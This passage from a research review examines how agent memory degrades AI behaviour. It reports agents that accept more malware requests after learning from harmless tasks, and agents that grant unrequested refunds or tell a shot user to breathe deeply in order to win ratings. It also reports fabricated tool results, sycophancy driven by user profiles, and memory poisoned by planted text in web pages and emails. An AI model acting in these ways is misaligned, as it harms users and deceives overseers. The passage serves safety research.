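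In an invented example, a clinician asks how many patients received a certain drug last month, and the agent's code counts prescriptions instead of patients. When someone asks about another drug, the program retrieves that code as the closest match, and the agent reuses it and repeats the mistake. The memory now contains two wrong cases, and the program may retrieve both for the next similar question.

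The researchers compared four rules for what to save.

| What the program saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting cases | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that an LLM approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every new case led to worse results than keeping only the starting cases, clearly so for two of the agents. Having an LLM filter the cases helped the health records agent a lot, even though the filter was poor. With the filter, the agent answered about 750 of 2,392 questions correctly, but the program saved nearly 1,800 new cases, so more than half of those must have been wrong. The driving agent did no better with the LLM's filter than with the starting cases alone.

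To confirm that the agents were copying errors, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's past outputs with correct ones. The agent did better with the correct outputs, and the gap widened over time when the original memory was unfiltered or filtered by an LLM. When they added errors to the starting cases, performance fell sharply within 500 tasks, even though the program saved nothing new.

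Deleting cases that had repeatedly led to poor results helped only when the judge was reliable. On network attacks, deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when a program with access to the correct answers judged the results, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when an LLM did. The program's check was meant to simulate a human reviewer, which few real agents have for every task.

These agents stored raw cases, not rewritten lessons. ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, worked well even with an inaccurate judge. A general lesson may be harder to copy literally than code, but the two studies used different tasks and kinds of error.

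### Fewer refusals after ordinary work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent can get worse even when its memory contains no wrong answers that someone could find. The paper uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that result from an agent's own learning.

Their main experiment on memory ran SE-Agent, a coding agent, on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. Over three rounds, the agent worked on 50 bugs from real software projects and distilled its attempts into strategies for later tasks. The researchers then gave it 160 requests to write malicious software, with and without this memory.

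Without the memory, the agent refused 99.4% of the 160 requests. With it, the agent refused 54.4% (87 requests). GPT-4o judged that the agent carried out 33 requests successfully with the memory, up from one without it. In the other 40 cases, the agent didn't refuse, but its code didn't count as a success. Learning from its attempts had also raised the share of bugs it fixed from 46% to 60%, so a developer who measured only performance would have seen an improvement.

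However, the comparison also changed the instructions. The prompt without memory only described the model as a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt with memory also encouraged the agent to use lessons from "successful software engineering tasks" to complete the current one. This wording may make a malicious request look like routine work. A control with the full instructions but no memories, like the empty sheet in the Dynamic Cheatsheet tests, would show how much of the drop came from the memories.

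Shao and colleagues found a similar decline with another model and memory system. After Qwen2.5-72B had built up a memory of ordinary programming exercises, it refused 11.9% of the malicious requests, down from 46.3%.

### A follow-up on seven models

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to seven models, using web browsing and simulated household chores. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks. One memory method extracted reusable routines in advance, and the other, ReasoningBank, added lessons as the agent worked. With the routines extracted in advance, every model carried out more harmful requests on all three safety benchmarks.

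The researchers also checked whether a longer prompt alone could cause this. They removed the memories and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser requests that each agent carried out. The memories came from ReasoningBank.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
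| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories therefore mattered, not just the length of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the fact that harmless tasks never call for a refusal, so the lessons drawn from them cover how to proceed but not when to stop. For example, a lesson on lighting a stove, learned from a harmless cooking task, also helps an agent that has been told to start a fire.

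Part of the increase came from memory helping agents format their commands, rather than making them less cautious. The researchers examined the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 39% of these cases in the household simulator were mainly due to formatting. The agent had previously done no harm because it failed to produce usable commands, and the memories showed it the right format. In the browser tests, formatting explained only 9% of Claude's cases.

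GPT-4o also gave more unsafe responses when it received more lessons at a time, even though each lesson was harmless. Extra lessons had lowered ReasoningBank's accuracy too, so retrieving fewer may improve both accuracy and safety.

The rise was steepest early, and no model returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. This is the closest follow-up to the SE-Agent result. It supports the direction of the effect better than its size, because none of the seven models lost close to 45 points. The safest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed by only five or six points on the browser tests.

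### Refunds for high ratings

In the second part of their study of memory, Shao and colleagues looked at agents that learn from ratings. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and a new request. The records favoured an action that had pleased people before but was wrong for the new request.

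In one case, a customer asks what the exchange policy is. The records show that refunds usually earn high satisfaction scores and explanations usually don't, so the agent grants a refund the customer didn't request. In a medical case, a user has been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offers reassurance and suggests deep breathing because advice to go to hospital had earned low scores.

The next table shows how many of the ten cases in each field led to an unsafe response in one run, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human judges disagreed on at most two cases per model.

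| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Without the records, none of the models gave an unsafe response. With them, the models chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases on average, and GPT-5 did so in 35%. Shao and colleagues name GPT-5 among the top models that exceeded 60%, but that figure is the average.

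They suggest that the models are more careful in medicine and finance because more is at stake. Claude Sonnet 4's answers support this. It told the user with the gunshot wound to call an ambulance and explained that safety had to override the satisfaction scores. But across all seven models, the total for medicine (50 of 70) was close to the total for sales (56), and only finance (22) was clearly lower.

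The set-up also pushed the agents towards the shortcut. The customer service prompt, for example, defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each action had reached that score. An agent that grants a refund is therefore partly following its instructions. The test shows what can happen when a developer gives an agent both a poor measure of success and a record of which actions have met it.

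In a separate experiment, the records built up on their own. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored their ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it with ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating.

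The record of that refund was accurate because the customer did give a high rating, so a check like TrustMem's would not have flagged it. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a later benchmark for harmful changes in memory, also found that models are susceptible to biased user feedback, including when they use a more elaborate memory system than the benchmark's own.

Agents with memory also invented results slightly more often. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks that required a tool and made sure the tool didn't work. GPT-4.1 made up a result in 60% of the tasks without memory and 70% with a store of past plans. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, the rate rose from 63% to 73%. Each increase is only three tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

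### Memories as references, and stored refusals

Shao and colleagues thought both problems might come from agents relying too heavily on past experience, so they added an instruction that the memories were "for reference only" and that the agent must decide independently, based on the current situation.

With the instruction, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, compared with 99.4% without memory. This restored 20 of the 72 refusals lost with memory. The share of malicious requests that succeeded fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the 40 cases with ratings, the average share of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The agent still fixed 60% of the software bugs, so the instruction did not visibly reduce its performance on that test.

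Some of this improvement may come from warnings suited to the task, such as a reminder about safety when writing code, which the researchers combined with the advice to treat memories as references. They conclude that prompts treat the symptoms, and that a fix would require better retrieval and models trained to resist bad memories.

The memory could also include examples of refusals. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into an agent's experience and controlled what it stored about them. The agent's safety kept getting worse when it stored only cases in which it had complied, but declined much less when it stored refusals, with or without cases of compliance. However, storing refusals also led the agent to complete fewer ordinary tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse harmless requests.

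In normal use, a judge that scores only task completion would count a correct refusal as a failure, and the consolidator could then write a lesson on how to avoid refusing. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related argument that a program that keeps the notes that improve task performance will gradually lose existing notes that matter for safety. For example, a rule to ask before deleting files may prevent a disaster once a year but only slow the agent down the rest of the time.

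### When the note is worse than the transcript

The experiments described so far compare an agent with memory to one without, so they don't show whether rewriting an experience does more harm than keeping it word for word. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested this with Claude models and GPT-5.6. The models could write notes about a session, and in later tasks they received either those notes or the session's transcript.

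In some sessions, the user told the agent, "you should prioritize speed here". With the resulting note in memory, GPT-5.6 took unsafe actions more often in all four comparisons, which covered tasks about asking for confirmation and tasks about checking its own work. The smallest increase was from 18% to 30%, and the largest was from 7% to 29%. When the model was given transcripts of the same sessions instead of the note, the rates stayed close to those without any memory.

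The likely reason is that most notes lost the limit set by the word "here". Only 22% of GPT-5.6's notes and 6% of the Claude models' tied the priority to that one task. The rest turned an instruction for one occasion into a broader one, as the rewrites of the Lisbon note did. Between 69% and 94% of the Claude models' notes about permissions also recorded a permission as a standing rule, compared with 15% of GPT-5.6's. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists another benchmark in which consolidation drops the limits on how an agent may use a source.

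This is the most direct evidence in this section that rewriting itself does harm, because the transcript and the note came from the same session. The note may do harm because it left out the user's condition, or because one short instruction stands out more than the same words in the middle of a long transcript. Testing a note that quoted the user exactly, including "here", would help to separate these explanations.

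### Profiles that make a model agree

Stored notes about a user can also make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user too readily. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term for cases where a user's stored beliefs or traits influence an answer that should not depend on them. An assistant should consider that a user is vegetarian when it suggests recipes, but not when it judges whether a claim about protein is true.

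*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. A model then read each student's conversation in pieces and condensed it into a profile.

The researchers gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted these from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. GPT-4o counted a reply as sycophantic only if it suggested no fault at all. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges about 82% of the time. The changes below are in percentage points.

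| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the full conversation | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation it came from. *The Memory Trap* reports a similar result with notes and transcripts, but in Jain and colleagues' study only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. They acknowledge that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

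Two other results are consistent with this. How well a model understood the student's personality did not significantly affect how much it agreed with the student. Conversations unrelated to the student also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points.

GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either kind of context, so the effect isn't inevitable. Llama 4 Scout reacted to the conversation but not to the profile. Its results are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of real conversations that made it produce nonsense.

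The students also rated political explanations that two of the models wrote with and without the students' conversations as context. Adding the conversation alone did not bring the explanations closer to the students' views. The explanations moved closer when the model had correctly inferred those views, but by at most half a point on a four-point scale. This test did not include profiles.

A larger study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026), found a smaller effect in the same direction. Placing a matching profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by about seven points on average. The gap between seven points and 45 probably reflects differences in the questions, instructions and models. The paper recommends that memory systems filter or rewrite profiles, or leave them out when a task calls for correcting the user.

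*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly tests whether an agent can ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the situation requires. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a form of agreement that only arises with memory, in which a model confirms something the user supposedly told it before, even though it isn't in the store.

The assistant's agreement can also feed back into the notes. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with his sister, and the assistant, influenced by his profile, assures him that he handled it well. A consolidator that gives the assistant's statements the same weight as the user's might record that he handles family conflicts well. That note could then make the assistant more likely to reassure him the next time he asks whether he was wrong.

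### Text planted by others

Other people can also influence a memory by placing text meant to change the agent's behaviour in the web pages, emails and documents it reads. If a consolidator summarises the session, it can store that text as an ordinary note, which can affect later sessions even if the agent never opens the source again. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, such notes become harder to recognise as the agent's behaviour adapts to them. Letta's read-only blocks and Anthropic's option to review a new store before use, both described earlier, can help. Shao and colleagues also recommend keeping earlier versions that a developer can restore, running safety tests before a changed memory goes live, and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences.
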